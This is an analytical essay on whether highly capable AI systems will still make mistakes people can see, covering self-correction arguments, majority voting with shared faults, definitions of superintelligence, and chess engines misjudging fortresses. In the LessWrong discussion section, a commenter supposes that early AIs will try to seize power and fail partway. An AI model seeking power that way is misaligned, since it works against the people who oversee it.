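A comment on Arbital's entry presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. It assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, since it would correct any bias it knew about. It also assumes that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the remaining errors in their own predictions.

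Now suppose that a superintelligence makes an error in some task that humans can predict. By the second assumption, the superintelligence can predict it too. By the first, it would already have corrected it, so the error would not remain, which contradicts the supposition. Humans can therefore predict none of its remaining errors, and it is efficient at all tasks. (The comment's last line reads "cannot be efficient at any task", but this must be a slip, because the comment sets out to prove the opposite.)

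The first assumption is reasonable when corrections are free. If people can tell that the agent's estimates on some kind of question are too low by r on average, then adding r to each of them reduces the average squared error by exactly r²:

average of (x − a − r)² = average of (x − a)² − r².

An agent that wants to be accurate therefore always gains by making a free correction that it knows about.

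However, the proof has a gap. Under the second assumption, the superintelligence can predict its error, but the first assumption applies only once it has made the prediction and so knows about the error. To close the gap, we would have to assume that it makes every prediction about itself that it can.

The second assumption is also true only by definition, so it isn't evidence that anybody will build a system that fits the definition. "Better than humans" has to mean better at predicting every kind of error, because a system that was better only on average could still miss one that people catch. General intelligence isn't enough for this unless greater intelligence improves every ability. There is no reason to grant the assumption for a human-level AI, because it would be about as good as competent people at predicting its own errors, and people often notice each other's mistakes.

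### Where the steps can fail

People regularly make mistakes that they can recognise. The online essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* opens with its author's habit of writing the wrong word or leaving one out, as in "otherwise times I simply a word". The author knows how to write the sentence correctly and would catch the slip on a second reading. Leela's blunder against Stockfish was similar, since a longer search would probably have prevented it.

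A simple model shows how much depends on using an ability consistently. Suppose that a system makes an error in a share e of its decisions, checks a decision with probability q, and catches an existing error with probability d when it checks. Then

share of decisions with an uncorrected error = e × (1 − q × d).

If e is 1% and d is 99%, a system that checks every decision is left with errors in 0.01% of them. If it checks only half, errors remain in about 0.5%, fifty times as many, even though it recognises errors just as well.

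A system may have good reasons not to check everything. A check is worth making only if

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of the check,

and that assumes the check always works. Suppose that an assistant gets 3 in 10,000 easy questions wrong, that each wrong answer costs the user $10, and that a second look costs one cent. Checking all 10,000 answers would cost $100 and prevent $30 of losses. An assistant that cared only about the total would skip the checks and make three mistakes that anyone could see. It would be acting efficiently by its own preferences. Stockfish makes a comparable trade when it prunes, since it misses some short checkmates in order to look much further ahead.

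This objection is weaker when more is at stake. If each wrong answer cost $1,000, checking would prevent $3,000 of losses for the same $100. A capable system with sensible priorities should therefore make fewer visible mistakes in important decisions than in trivial ones, if it can tell which are which.

A person may also have evidence that the system lacks. Step 2 concerns reasoning, but a cook who sees a pan smoking can spot a mistake without reasoning better than a system that has only the recipe. The argument holds only if the system has access to whatever the person can see, and checks it.

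Finally, a system may repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. If it has misread a question, it may check its answer against the same misreading and approve the answer. A more thorough check of the same kind would not help.

### Predictable and visible mistakes

Efficiency rules out predictable mistakes, but not all visible ones. Suppose a system answers 10,000 easy questions and gets three of them wrong at random. If one of its answers is that 7 × 8 is 54, anyone can see the mistake, but nobody could have known beforehand which three answers would be wrong. Someone who picked three questions would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of the wrong ones. If the wrong answers are also too high as often as too low, the system has no bias that people could correct. But if it answered ten million such questions a day, it would give about 3,000 obviously wrong answers.

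If reading the answers took no effort, then reading each one and correcting the wrong ones would be a better strategy than the system's own, and the system wouldn't be instrumentally efficient. But if the effort outweighs the harm from the mistakes, as in the example of the assistant, the system loses nothing by leaving them in.

The comparison with markets also suggests a stricter standard, because a buyer sees the price of a share before predicting how it will change. If people may likewise see the system's answer before predicting its error, anyone who knows the multiplication table can predict that 54 is too low. Under this standard, an efficient system would make no mistake that people can recognise on sight, but it would have to reread every answer at least as carefully as they do.

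People can also predict an error that nobody can see in any single case. Suppose that a program's estimates of building costs are 1% too high on average, while individual estimates typically miss by 20% in either direction. The uncertainty in the average error of n estimates is about 20%/√n, so people would need around 1,600 estimates before the bias was twice the uncertainty. They could then subtract 1% from every new estimate and expect to improve on the program.

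How much should someone trust their own judgement when a system seems to have made a mistake? Let v be the share of its decisions that are real mistakes and look wrong to the observer, and f the share that are sound but look wrong anyway. Then

chance that an apparent mistake is real = v / (v + f).

When an amateur plays a somewhat stronger opponent, v might be 2% and f 5%, so an apparent blunder is real 29% of the time. Against a top engine, v might be 0.01% and f 20%, since many of the engine's good moves look odd. An apparent blunder is then real only 0.05% of the time, so the amateur should nearly always assume that the engine is right. One commenter on Arbital estimates that when Google Maps gives directions that look stupid, they are actually wrong about 40% of the time.

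In the multiplication example, v is 0.03%. An adult who knows the table might wrongly reject one correct answer in a million, so f is 0.0001% and an apparent mistake is real more than 99% of the time. The adult should not doubt that 7 × 8 is 56, even if the system is far better at mathematics in general. Deferring to a strong system makes much more sense where people often misjudge good decisions than where they hardly ever do.

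### Error correction and shared faults

*Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes a more technical case that advanced AI systems will be almost free of serious mistakes. The essay starts from the observation that errors can enter thought at different levels. A person can misspell a word, write a grammatical sentence that contains a small logical error, or write a whole program based on a false assumption. A neural network that generates images works from general features down to individual pixels, so an error near the end spoils a small patch, while an earlier one can put an extra eye in the middle of a limb. The essay predicts that error correction will keep superintelligent AIs from making stranger errors, even though they will have deeper thought processes and connect ideas that are even less closely related.

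Error correction can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. John von Neumann proved that if each part of a classical computer fails less often than some fixed threshold, a moderate amount of extra machinery can make the whole computer's failure rate as low as desired. Ben-Or and Aharonov proved a similar result for quantum computers. The essay's example is a transistor that makes errors 10% of the time. Reducing the rate to 1% and then 0.1% might take quite a few transistors, but after that each added copy of the correcting circuit reduces it exponentially.

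Majority voting is a simple way to do this. Suppose that three copies of a system answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

chance of a wrong majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p at 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. For a second layer, nine copies vote in three groups of three, and the groups then vote on the result. Putting 2.8% into the same formula gives an error rate of 0.23%. A third layer, with 27 copies, lowers it to about 0.0016%, or one in 60,000.

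The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Copies of one trained network have the same training data and the same learned weaknesses, so a question that misleads one of them may well mislead them all. Suppose that each copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but that on 2% of the questions a shared fault makes every copy wrong. On the remaining 98%, each copy must then be wrong with probability 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%, for the total to come to 10%. Voting reduces only these separate errors. With three copies, the majority is wrong with probability

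0.02 + 0.98 × [3(0.082)² − 2(0.082)³] ≈ 3.9%.

| Copies | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate with a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| 27 | 0.0016% | 2.0% |

No number of copies can bring the rate below 2%. With nine copies, the shared fault already causes about 95% of the remaining errors.

Voting therefore removes random slips, which people could not have predicted anyway, and leaves the faults that appear every time a certain kind of question comes up. People can learn to predict those faults, so a system that votes among its own copies may make far fewer mistakes and still not be efficient. The simple strategy against superhuman Go programs seems to exploit a fault of this kind, since it beats them consistently.

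A checker with different weaknesses would do better. Running code can expose an error that every copy of the model that wrote it would miss, and checking whether several answers are consistent with each other may do the same. If a checker missed only a tenth of the shared faults and caught everything else, the lowest possible rate in the example would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

The essay discusses whether a system could recognise its errors in the first place, but not faults that all copies share. It acknowledges that "error" is a fuzzy concept for human-like thought, but argues that recognising an error is often much easier than having the right thought. It cites P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes a search, but checking that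 101 × 103 works takes one multiplication. Many practical questions don't have this property. Judging whether a ten-year plan for a health service is sound may be nearly as hard as writing a good one.

The essay also accepts that a thinker should not suppress every error all the time. Too much error turns a long train of thought into noise after a few steps, but with too little, the essay argues, the thinker may drop an interesting thought before exploring it because it was not the most interesting one available. The best level is somewhere in between, and a system at that level can recheck an important decision more rigorously to remove the remaining errors. Humans can do this too, as when a mathematician turns a conjecture into a proof, but according to the essay we don't do it enough, and evolution has left our ability to correct ourselves uneven.

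The essay therefore predicts that a self-designed AI could avoid all errors "whenever it desired", with a probability as close to certainty as it liked. Minor slips could remain where the AI did not bother to remove them, and some would be visible. The prediction also concerns an AI that builds error correction into its own design, whereas a network trained on examples might correct itself as unevenly as people do.

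### Does it matter whether an AI is efficient?

A commenter on Arbital questions whether efficiency is an important threshold. The commenter takes epistemic efficiency to mean roughly "smarter in every way", and points out that people usually talk about systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways. Neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when the last human advantage disappears, though it does become harder for humans to do anything useful. Efficiency would then be enough for many of the consequences people care about, but necessary for almost none of them.

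The dispute began with corporations, which the entry does not count as superintelligences because they are not efficient. The commenter replies that this has little bearing on why people make the comparison. We can reasonably ask how to get an organisation to act on the values people want it to have, and many solutions for AI might also work for organisations. The commenter thinks that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and is willing to assume, at least as a first step, that it is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

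The reply to this comment concedes that efficiency is a very strong property and that people often assume more of it than their conclusions need. It still defends the concept, arguing that efficiency is plausible given enough raw cognitive power, has understandable precedents in market prices and games, and separates superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. It adds that the concept provides a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will pursue a goal by a method that a human could easily improve on.

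These are good reasons to keep the concept, and they are compatible with most of the objection. But according to the reply, an AI that is not efficient in any domain is also "not relevant", because it could not even play superhuman chess. This is hard to reconcile with the concession in Arbital's own entry that a human may sometimes find a better move than a chess program that would still beat that human.

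The objection seems right about danger and usefulness, so even if AI systems keep making visible mistakes, that alone is no reason to expect them to be safe. But the objection does not affect the question of whether visible mistakes disappear, and efficiency is very relevant to that question.

### Could a dangerous AI be bad at learning from its mistakes?

*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considered self-correction in more practical terms. Hua argued that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society could cause a catastrophe through overconfidence, even without bad intentions. Such a system might build dangerous technology or design new institutions in the mistaken belief that the result would be safe.

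A commenter in the thread, JG, disagreed and thought that any agent worth fearing would notice its own overconfidence after a few experiences and work out how to correct it. This is a more modest version of the self-correction argument, since it lets the agent make the mistake a few times first.

Another commenter, FS, thought that an agent could be capable enough to build a superintelligence and still be far from efficient, learning from its mistakes but not as well as possible. FS pointed out that the most successful people are largely not the best calibrated. When someone is well calibrated, the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is only one useful ability, and effort spent on improving it might do more good elsewhere. FS expected the first such agents to notice their overconfidence, but not necessarily to be able to fix it without losing more in other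 abilities than they gained.

JG replied that the fix takes basically no effort, because the agent can lower its confidence from what it would otherwise have been. This works well if the agent is equally overconfident about everything. But suppose it claims 90% confidence in all its answers, and is right 90% of the time about engineering and 50% of the time about politics. If it answers equal numbers of questions on each, it is right 70% of the time overall. Lowering its confidence to 70% on every answer would make it underconfident about engineering and leave it overconfident about politics. To do better, it has to discover that its accuracy differs between the two subjects.

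FS agreed that an agent could do this for any particular class of questions, such as the chance that a patient with crushing chest pain will have raised troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage. The agent could collect past cases, test its estimates against them, and build a model to correct its future estimates. But FS expected it to remain worse than people on questions where the true answers are harder for it to obtain than for them, or where people need fewer examples to pick out an important subgroup. It might also not have calibrated itself on a question that seemed unimportant until the world changed.

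JG accepted that there may well be subjects where the first dangerous AIs are not efficient relative to humans, and that they might make poor predictions where data are scarce. But JG found it implausible that an agent otherwise good at research would be overconfident about everything, because so many kinds of experience would expose the overconfidence. By this point the two disagreed less than their tone suggested. FS guessed that the chance that the first dangerous AIs will be much worse than humans at learning from their mistakes is "maybe 30%".

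A participant in Hua's thread added that overconfidence makes an AI less capable, because the AI starts plans that fail. This person expected the first AIs that try to seize power to misjudge their chances and fail partway through, which would give people some warning. Those failures would be visible mistakes, and the AIs that made them would already be dangerous. But the warning would come too late if people had trusted an overconfident system with a project they could not undo.

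## Whether greater intelligence means being better at everything

JG and FS were arguing about whether an AI could be very good at research but worse than people at learning from its mistakes. The same question applies to any other ability. Many people feel that a system far more intelligent than they are could not fail at something they find easy. How far that is true depends partly on what "more intelligent" means.

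### What the definitions settle

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition excludes a system that fails at many elementary tasks, even if it is very good at physics. But "virtually" leaves room for a few exceptions. If we sorted all mental work into 200 domains, a system that far exceeded people in 198 would presumably qualify, and it could still make obvious mistakes in the other two.

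A system with no exceptions could still make visible mistakes, because the definition compares performance over a whole domain, while a mistake is a single decision, like the wrong answer to 7 × 8 in the earlier example.

Other definitions are stricter. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". His definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one, designing machines. A machine that was excellent at design but bad at counting could start the same process without meeting his definition.

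*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a hostile essay by Internet of Bugs, quotes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as using "superintelligence" for AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The essay objects that the book runs several definitions together, because the same passage also speaks of being smarter than humanity collectively. This objection is fair, since a system might beat each individual at almost every task and still make errors that a team of specialists would catch.

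If a superintelligence must by definition never miscount chairs, then a system that does so is not a superintelligence, even if it outdoes every scientist. People would still have to decide how far to trust such a system.

"Human-level" allows many more failures. In a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, DeepMind describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". An AI could fit that description and still be worse than humans at nearly half of the tasks. If "human-level" means equal to a person overall, strengths in some tasks can make up for failures in others. In the invented scores below, a competent adult gets 100 on every task.

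| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 102 | 160 |
| Recalling facts | 99 | 140 |
| Writing a short program | 101 | 130 |
| Planning a journey | 98 | 60 |
| Counting objects in a photograph | 100 | 10 |
| **Average** | **100** | **100** |
| **Lowest score** | **98** | **10** |

Both systems are human-level on average. System A would make roughly the mistakes that people expect from a colleague, while System B would get the counting wrong nearly every time. So we can infer almost nothing about whether an AI's mistakes will be visible from knowing that it is human-level overall.

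### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems like System B "savant systems". In her forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorse and extend, she defines a savant system as an AI with some abilities below those of a normal human and at least one above. She counts current chatbots as savant systems and argues that, even if developers fixed all their deficiencies, the chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in other respects to behave like a normal person. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike first and superhuman later may be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage may never come.

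Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, from which Schneider's term comes. They instead use "strange intelligence" for intelligence with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A dog's intelligence is fairly familiar to us and an octopus's much less so, but both animals, like us, have to find food and mates. AI systems share neither our evolutionary history nor our biology, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider them the strangest intelligences we have met.

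They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they find no neutral way to weigh strengths against weaknesses because there are so many possible goals and environments. In the invented example, System B's overall score depends heavily on how its five task scores are combined. It scores 122.5 if translation gets half the weight and the other four tasks share the rest equally, but about 66 if counting gets half the weight instead. A rule that penalises very low scores, such as taking the fifth root of the product of all five, gives it about 71. System A stays within a point of 100 under all these rules. People may therefore agree about everything System B can do and still disagree about whether it is smarter than a human.

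A single number for intelligence would be more useful if one ability determined performance on every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does, even in humans, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that people have a collection of more specific abilities. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to treat it as the same ability as solving word puzzles. IQ tests may measure something broader in people, but language models already score above the human average on them, and nobody concludes that the models can do everything an average person can.

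They conclude that we should expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. They compare these failures to humans falling for optical illusions, which would look ridiculous to a creature immune to them but is no evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

Optical illusions also show how a system can get around a weakness it still has. A person who knows that two lines look unequal because of an illusion can measure them with a ruler and give the right answer, even though the lines still look unequal. An AI that counts badly could similarly run a separate counting program, if it knew that it needed to.

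Intelligence could also have many dimensions without every system being weak on some of them. Height and weight are different dimensions, and there is no neutral way to combine them into one measure of size, but one person can be both taller and heavier than another. Similarly, an AI system could be ahead of people on every dimension of intelligence, and so ahead overall however the dimensions were combined. Chilson and Schwitzgebel need a further reason to expect that AI systems won't be ahead on all of them.

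### Does a different design leave lasting weaknesses?

They write that as long as AI systems work so differently from brains, people will likely continue to outperform machines in some ways, even if the machines become extremely good at the work that graduate students and professors take pride in. They compare AI with flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. The wings all work, but they are built differently and do well in different conditions. By analogy, an image classifier that agrees with people about most pictures should fail on different pictures from the ones that confuse people, as one did with the altered panda.

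This is a convincing argument that the failures will be different, but a less convincing one that people will always do something better. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and people aren't more accurate than it at any kind of long division. Suppose that a system's error rate ranges from a thousandth of the human rate on its best tasks to 50 times the human rate on its worst. If its developers cut all its error rates by a factor of 100, even the worst would be only half the human rate. The system's design could be just as foreign as before, and its failures would still follow a strange pattern, but people would no longer be better at any task.

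Humans would keep a lasting advantage only if some AI errors did not shrink with the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest why this might happen. They think limits in data and optimisation make AI systems highly unlikely to replicate every human capacity. This is plausible for skills that people rarely write down or film, such as judging by touch whether a screw is about to strip. But it could stop being true of any particular skill once developers found a way to collect the data. Their list of current weaknesses, which includes manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes, shows that such gaps exist but not how long they will last.

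Even if people stayed better than an AI system at some tasks, the system would not always make visible mistakes on them. If it can identify those tasks, it can ask people to do them. People would then see a request for help, and would see a mistake only when the system failed to identify a task it needed help with.

### When a large lead outweighs differences of style

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) makes fun of the idea that every mind is just better at some things and worse at others. Its main character, Mr Humman, plays at a small-town chess club and believes that he has reached the "top tier", where players differ only in style. He gives himself a 40% chance against Mr Assi, a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa points out that an International Master needs a rating of at least 2400, so Humman would have to be rated about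 2330. (Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 0.4 does correspond to a gap of 70 points.) Assi beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay.

Humman objects that a single number can't describe his play, because some players are better at forks and others at skewers, two common tactics. Tessa grants that the number is a simplification. For each position, she imagines an arrow that shows which of two players would probably choose the better move, and by how much. When Humman is compared with the club champion, Mr Neumann, perhaps 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann. The arrows line up well enough, though not perfectly, for ratings to predict who wins.

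Tessa says Humman would still choose better than Neumann in about one position in ten, though it matters whether he knows which ones. She also says that other International Masters might find weaknesses in Assi's play, but that this doesn't mean Humman could find them or that his strengths would match them. She expects humans to face the same problem with a superintelligence.

In a simple model, the stronger side's advantage varies from one kind of task to another and follows a bell curve. Whether the weaker side is still better at some kinds of task then depends on the average advantage divided by its standard deviation, or spread.

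| Average lead ÷ spread | Share of task types where the weaker side does better | Number in a million task types |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

The row with 1.28 corresponds to Tessa's 90%. With a lead of three times the spread, the weaker side is still better at 1,350 of a million kinds of task, which agrees well with the prediction that very capable systems will occasionally fail at something obvious. With a lead of five times the spread, the weaker side would probably be better at none.

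So Yudkowsky and his opponents could both be describing possible systems, depending on whether the spread grows along with the lead. If each improvement adds about the same amount to every ability, the lead soon outweighs the differences between abilities, but if each improvement multiplies existing abilities, those differences remain. Doubling all of System B's scores would raise its average to 200 but its counting score to only 20, and it would need a tenfold improvement to count as well as a person. The bell curve may also be too optimistic, since one defect in a system's design can produce a much larger weakness than its other scores would suggest.

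Tessa's answer to the problem of spread is that a superintelligence could examine its own code and fix the flaws it sees, which would improve its weakest abilities first. But this is the self-correction argument again, and it works only for flaws the system notices.

Humman's worst argument comes from computer science, where he has read that a mind able to simulate any process is already as smart as possible. Tessa replies that this would make an unprogrammed computer chip as intelligent as a human. A person with endless time could work through a language model's calculations with pen and paper without understanding what the model was reasoning about. Tessa is right, so even a very general AI could have particular weaknesses.

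She also has a good reply to anyone who denies that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall. Such arguments usually prove too much, she says, because they would also show that a human is no smarter than a squirrel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would resist any single ranking, but their prediction of occasional failures is compatible with one, since people outthink squirrels at nearly everything but still sometimes trust a branch that a squirrel would avoid.

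Assi, the story's hero, tells Humman that Humman surely knows many things Assi does not, just not about chess, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth". One player can be better than another throughout a small domain, but a larger domain has more room for exceptions. The story then applies the lesson of the chess club to intelligence in general, and Assi's remark is a reason to be less confident about that step than about the chess.

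### Moves that are right against one opponent

Tessa's arrows depend on one move being better than another regardless of who is playing. A few days after the story appeared, apriiori replied with another story, *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, in which a being from outside Tessa's simulated world asks her what makes a move better. The being says that engines mostly agree but sometimes differ substantially, and that one engine may change its evaluation if it runs for longer. Elite players also choose moves to suit the opponent. They may prepare an opening that loses 30 centipawns by an engine's count if they expect the other player to be unprepared for it, and in fast games they sometimes give up half a pawn or more to reach a complicated position they expect to handle better than their opponent.

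apriiori goes further and argues that a move that loses against perfect play can be a better choice than one that wins. The forced win might begin with a queen sacrifice and continue through a long line that the player would probably get wrong, while the refutation of the losing move might be something that no opponent would ever find. The essay guesses that such cases are exceptions in high-level play, though not very rare ones. Move C in the earlier example, which lost by force but had the highest expected score, is a milder case, since the alternatives there only drew.

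A comment on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* describes an extreme case of this, a chess program that knows the result of every position under perfect play. It resigns as soon as its position is lost and offers a draw as soon as its position is level. The program never does worse than the result perfect play would guarantee, but the commenter thinks it might not reach a rating of 1000, because weak opponents would have given it many chances to win if it had played on. Even a beginner could see that it was a mistake to resign to someone who didn't know how to finish the game.

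Even if the reply is right, Humman would still lose to Assi under any sensible measure of move quality. The reply's author accepts that ratings mostly work and is confident that a superintelligence that "just trounces humanity" is possible in principle.

In the reply, Tessa also notices that it would not matter if Neumann played Humman's favourite opening badly, as long as he could play well *against* it. Strong players can steer the game away from what they do badly. AlphaGo may have done something like this with the joseki that Redmond suspected it of misplaying, since both copies seemed to avoid them. A system may therefore have a weakness that people could easily recognise but seldom see until an opponent looks for it.

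Style does seem to matter less between very strong players, at least in games. Another commenter on the story cites *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), in which Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that more skilled strategies generally beat less skilled ones, while strategies of similar skill can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles matter less as play approaches perfection, just as a spinning top narrows towards its tip. This favours Yudkowsky's side, but it only concerns who beats whom. A nearly perfect program might still misjudge a kind of position that hardly ever affects the result.

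### Faults that developers have no reason to fix

Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe expect the first AGI to have many faults, because all complex software has bugs and all humans and animals have mental flaws. They argue that we should assume anything true of both groups will also be true of AGI, unless there is a very good reason to think otherwise. They expect developers to remove the faults that interfere with the system's main work and leave many of the others. For example, Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not make him worse at chess, so his chess career would not have corrected them.

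These sceptics don't think that self-correction would solve the problem, because a faulty system would correct itself with faulty methods. They imagine an AI that is almost 100% certain that the earth is flat. As evidence to the contrary came in, it would invent ever more elaborate conspiracies to explain it away. The arithmetic is less gloomy than that. Suppose that the AI gives a round earth a chance of one in a trillion, and that each independent observation is twice as likely if the earth is round. After n observations, the odds in favour of a round earth are

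odds = 2^n / 1,000,000,000,000,

which pass even after 40 observations. The AI would remain stuck only if its certainty were total, or if it misjudged the observations themselves, for example by assuming that someone had faked them all. Some faults are like this, but most false beliefs probably aren't.

The main objection is that developers will remove the faults that matter. They will keep improving an AGI after the first version, and will have found and fixed many faults by the time a version works well enough to do anything important. They also have commercial reasons to train it in a wide range of abilities, including planning and persuasion, so fewer of its abilities would go untested than the comparison with Fischer suggests. A system that understands its own limits can also plan around them, for example by choosing a plan that doesn't require a backflip if it can't do one.

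The sceptics reply that some plans include steps that have no practice data. Programs became superhuman at Go quickly because they could play millions of games against themselves, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than people expected, partly because rare events on the road cannot be practised in the same way. This is a reasonable argument that the faults will take longer to disappear, but a weaker argument that they never will, since developers can keep collecting data on rare events.

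Another objection is that "bug" covers too much, from a program that crashes when it divides by zero to a person who holds a false belief. These faults differ in how easily people notice them. Users complain when a system crashes or miscounts, so developers can fix those faults, but nobody complains about a mistake that nobody can see. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 faults that people can recognise and 1,000 that they can't, and each new version removes half of the recognisable faults but only 5% of the others. After five versions, about 31 recognisable faults and 774 unrecognisable ones remain, so the recognisable share has fallen from 50% to about 4%.

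This gives some support to the claim that most of a mature system's mistakes would be ones that humans cannot see, but not to the claim that all of them would be. The argument doesn't require the system to be efficient or even especially intelligent. The 31 faults that remain would tend to be rare or cause users little trouble, because developers have the least reason to look for such faults. Each new version may also introduce faults of its own, so the number need not keep falling.

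## Chess engine mistakes that people can see

Chess engines misjudge fortresses, a fault that is easy to recognise but comes up so rarely that developers have had little reason to fix it. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a simple example. White has more pieces than Black, including rooks, but they can't do any damage. Black doesn't have to capture a rook when White offers one, and can safely move the king around for the rest of the game. The essay calls this an obvious draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning and changes its evaluation only when the fifty-move rule comes within reach of its search. That rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

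The essay's author found the same fault in an ordinary puzzle. After hours of work, the author and a friend decided that the position was a draw, because about ten moves in they would be a couple of pawns ahead but facing a fortress. The engine evaluated the position as winning and suggested a line, but its evaluation soon fell to a draw when they stepped through the moves. The author no longer has a record of the position, so nobody can check this case.

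### Why a longer search doesn't help

The Penrose Institute, which studies human consciousness through physics, publicised a more extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But White's pawns trap all of Black's pieces and pawns except the bishops. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never check White's king if it stays on light squares. White could take a rook with a pawn, but that would free Black's other pieces and lose the game. Black can't lose either, because the bishops can stay close enough together to protect each other from White's king, as Penrose explained in a solution reproduced by Futility Closet (2020).

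A person who notices all this has ruled out a Black win in every continuation at once, however long it is. An engine has to work through the continuations. With the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, Black's lead is

9 + (2 × 5) + (3 × 3) + 1 = 29 pawns.

ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that the engines Fritz 13 and Houdini put Black ahead by 31.72 and 24.91 pawns, respectively. Both figures are close to a simple count of the pieces.

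Engines of that period evaluated a position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish did this:

value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The features included trapped pieces as well as material, but deducting a pawn or two for each trapped piece still leaves Black with an enormous lead. To evaluate a fortress correctly, the engine would have to multiply the whole sum by zero. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network for its evaluation instead of adding up features in this way, but it can still misjudge a fortress.

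The search can't correct the error. Black's bishops have plenty of harmless moves, so nearly every line ends with Black about 29 pawns ahead. Minimax returns the value at the end of one line, so if these values are all close to 29, the result will be too, whether the search goes 10 half-moves deep or 50. A repeated position would count as a draw, but Black, who seems to be ahead, can avoid repetition with another harmless move.

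The draw appears only when

half-moves since the last capture or pawn move + search depth ≥ 100.

Fritz looked 20 moves ahead, or 40 half-moves, so the players would have had to make 60 more half-moves before it found the draw. To find it immediately, an engine would need to search 100 half-moves ahead. If it considered an average of 1.5 moves at each half-move, as Stockfish 15.1 does at high depths, it would have to examine about 4 × 10^17 positions (1.5^100). At the 70 million positions a second that Silver and colleagues give for Stockfish, that would take more than 180 years. Engines save some of this work by storing positions they have already searched.

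Most errors at the search horizon disappear much sooner. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a game from the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine rated as winning for him. Leko let his engine run longer and found that Leko's own mating attack would win instead. The longer search helped because there was a checkmate to find, whereas a search of a fortress finds nothing until the fifty-move rule takes effect.

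Anyone who recognises a fortress can predict that the engine's evaluation will be too favourable to the side with more pieces, and can correct it to zero. Stockfish is therefore not epistemically efficient in these positions, even relative to a beginner.

### Why the fault persists

Stockfish's developers test every proposed change on fishtest, a system that plays the changed version against the existing one in a long series of games. According to a reply to the essay on Stockfish, fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The reply's author thinks it wouldn't be very difficult to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

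A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose that recognising a fortress would gain half a point in one test game out of 1,000. The average gain is then 0.0005 points per game, or about 0.35 Elo points. If results typically differ from the average by 0.3 points, the developers need

(2 × 0.3 / 0.0005)² = 1.44 million games

before the gain is twice the uncertainty. The new code would also slow down the search a little in every game. If the slower search cost more than 0.0005 points per game, the change would make Stockfish weaker and should fail the test.

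Programmers can fix the fault if they care more about fortresses than about winning games. Joseph Ellis adapted Stockfish into Crystal, an engine for solving problems that includes code for detecting fortresses. A contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, pointed out that a simple check of which pieces block which would show that only Black's bishops can ever move. That leaves three bishops against a king, for which a program can build a tablebase in about a tenth of a second. The contributor thought engines are designed to beat other engines that don't understand much about chess either.

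Programs that learn from self-play have a similar problem, because they learn mostly about positions that come up in their own games. Zahavy and colleagues gave a version of AlphaZero 53 fortresses and Penrose-like positions, with a million simulated lines of play for each. It solved 3.64% of them, or about two. For the original Penrose position, its network alone predicted a win for White, and its search then predicted a loss for White.

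The researchers next let AlphaZero begin some of its practice games from these positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 51 of the 53 (96.23%). When they trained it on only some of the positions and tested it on the others, it solved 88.24%. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one, its solve rate was only 11.76%, so what it learned applied mainly to positions very similar to those it had practised. It solved the full set after they varied the counter for the fifty-move rule during practice.

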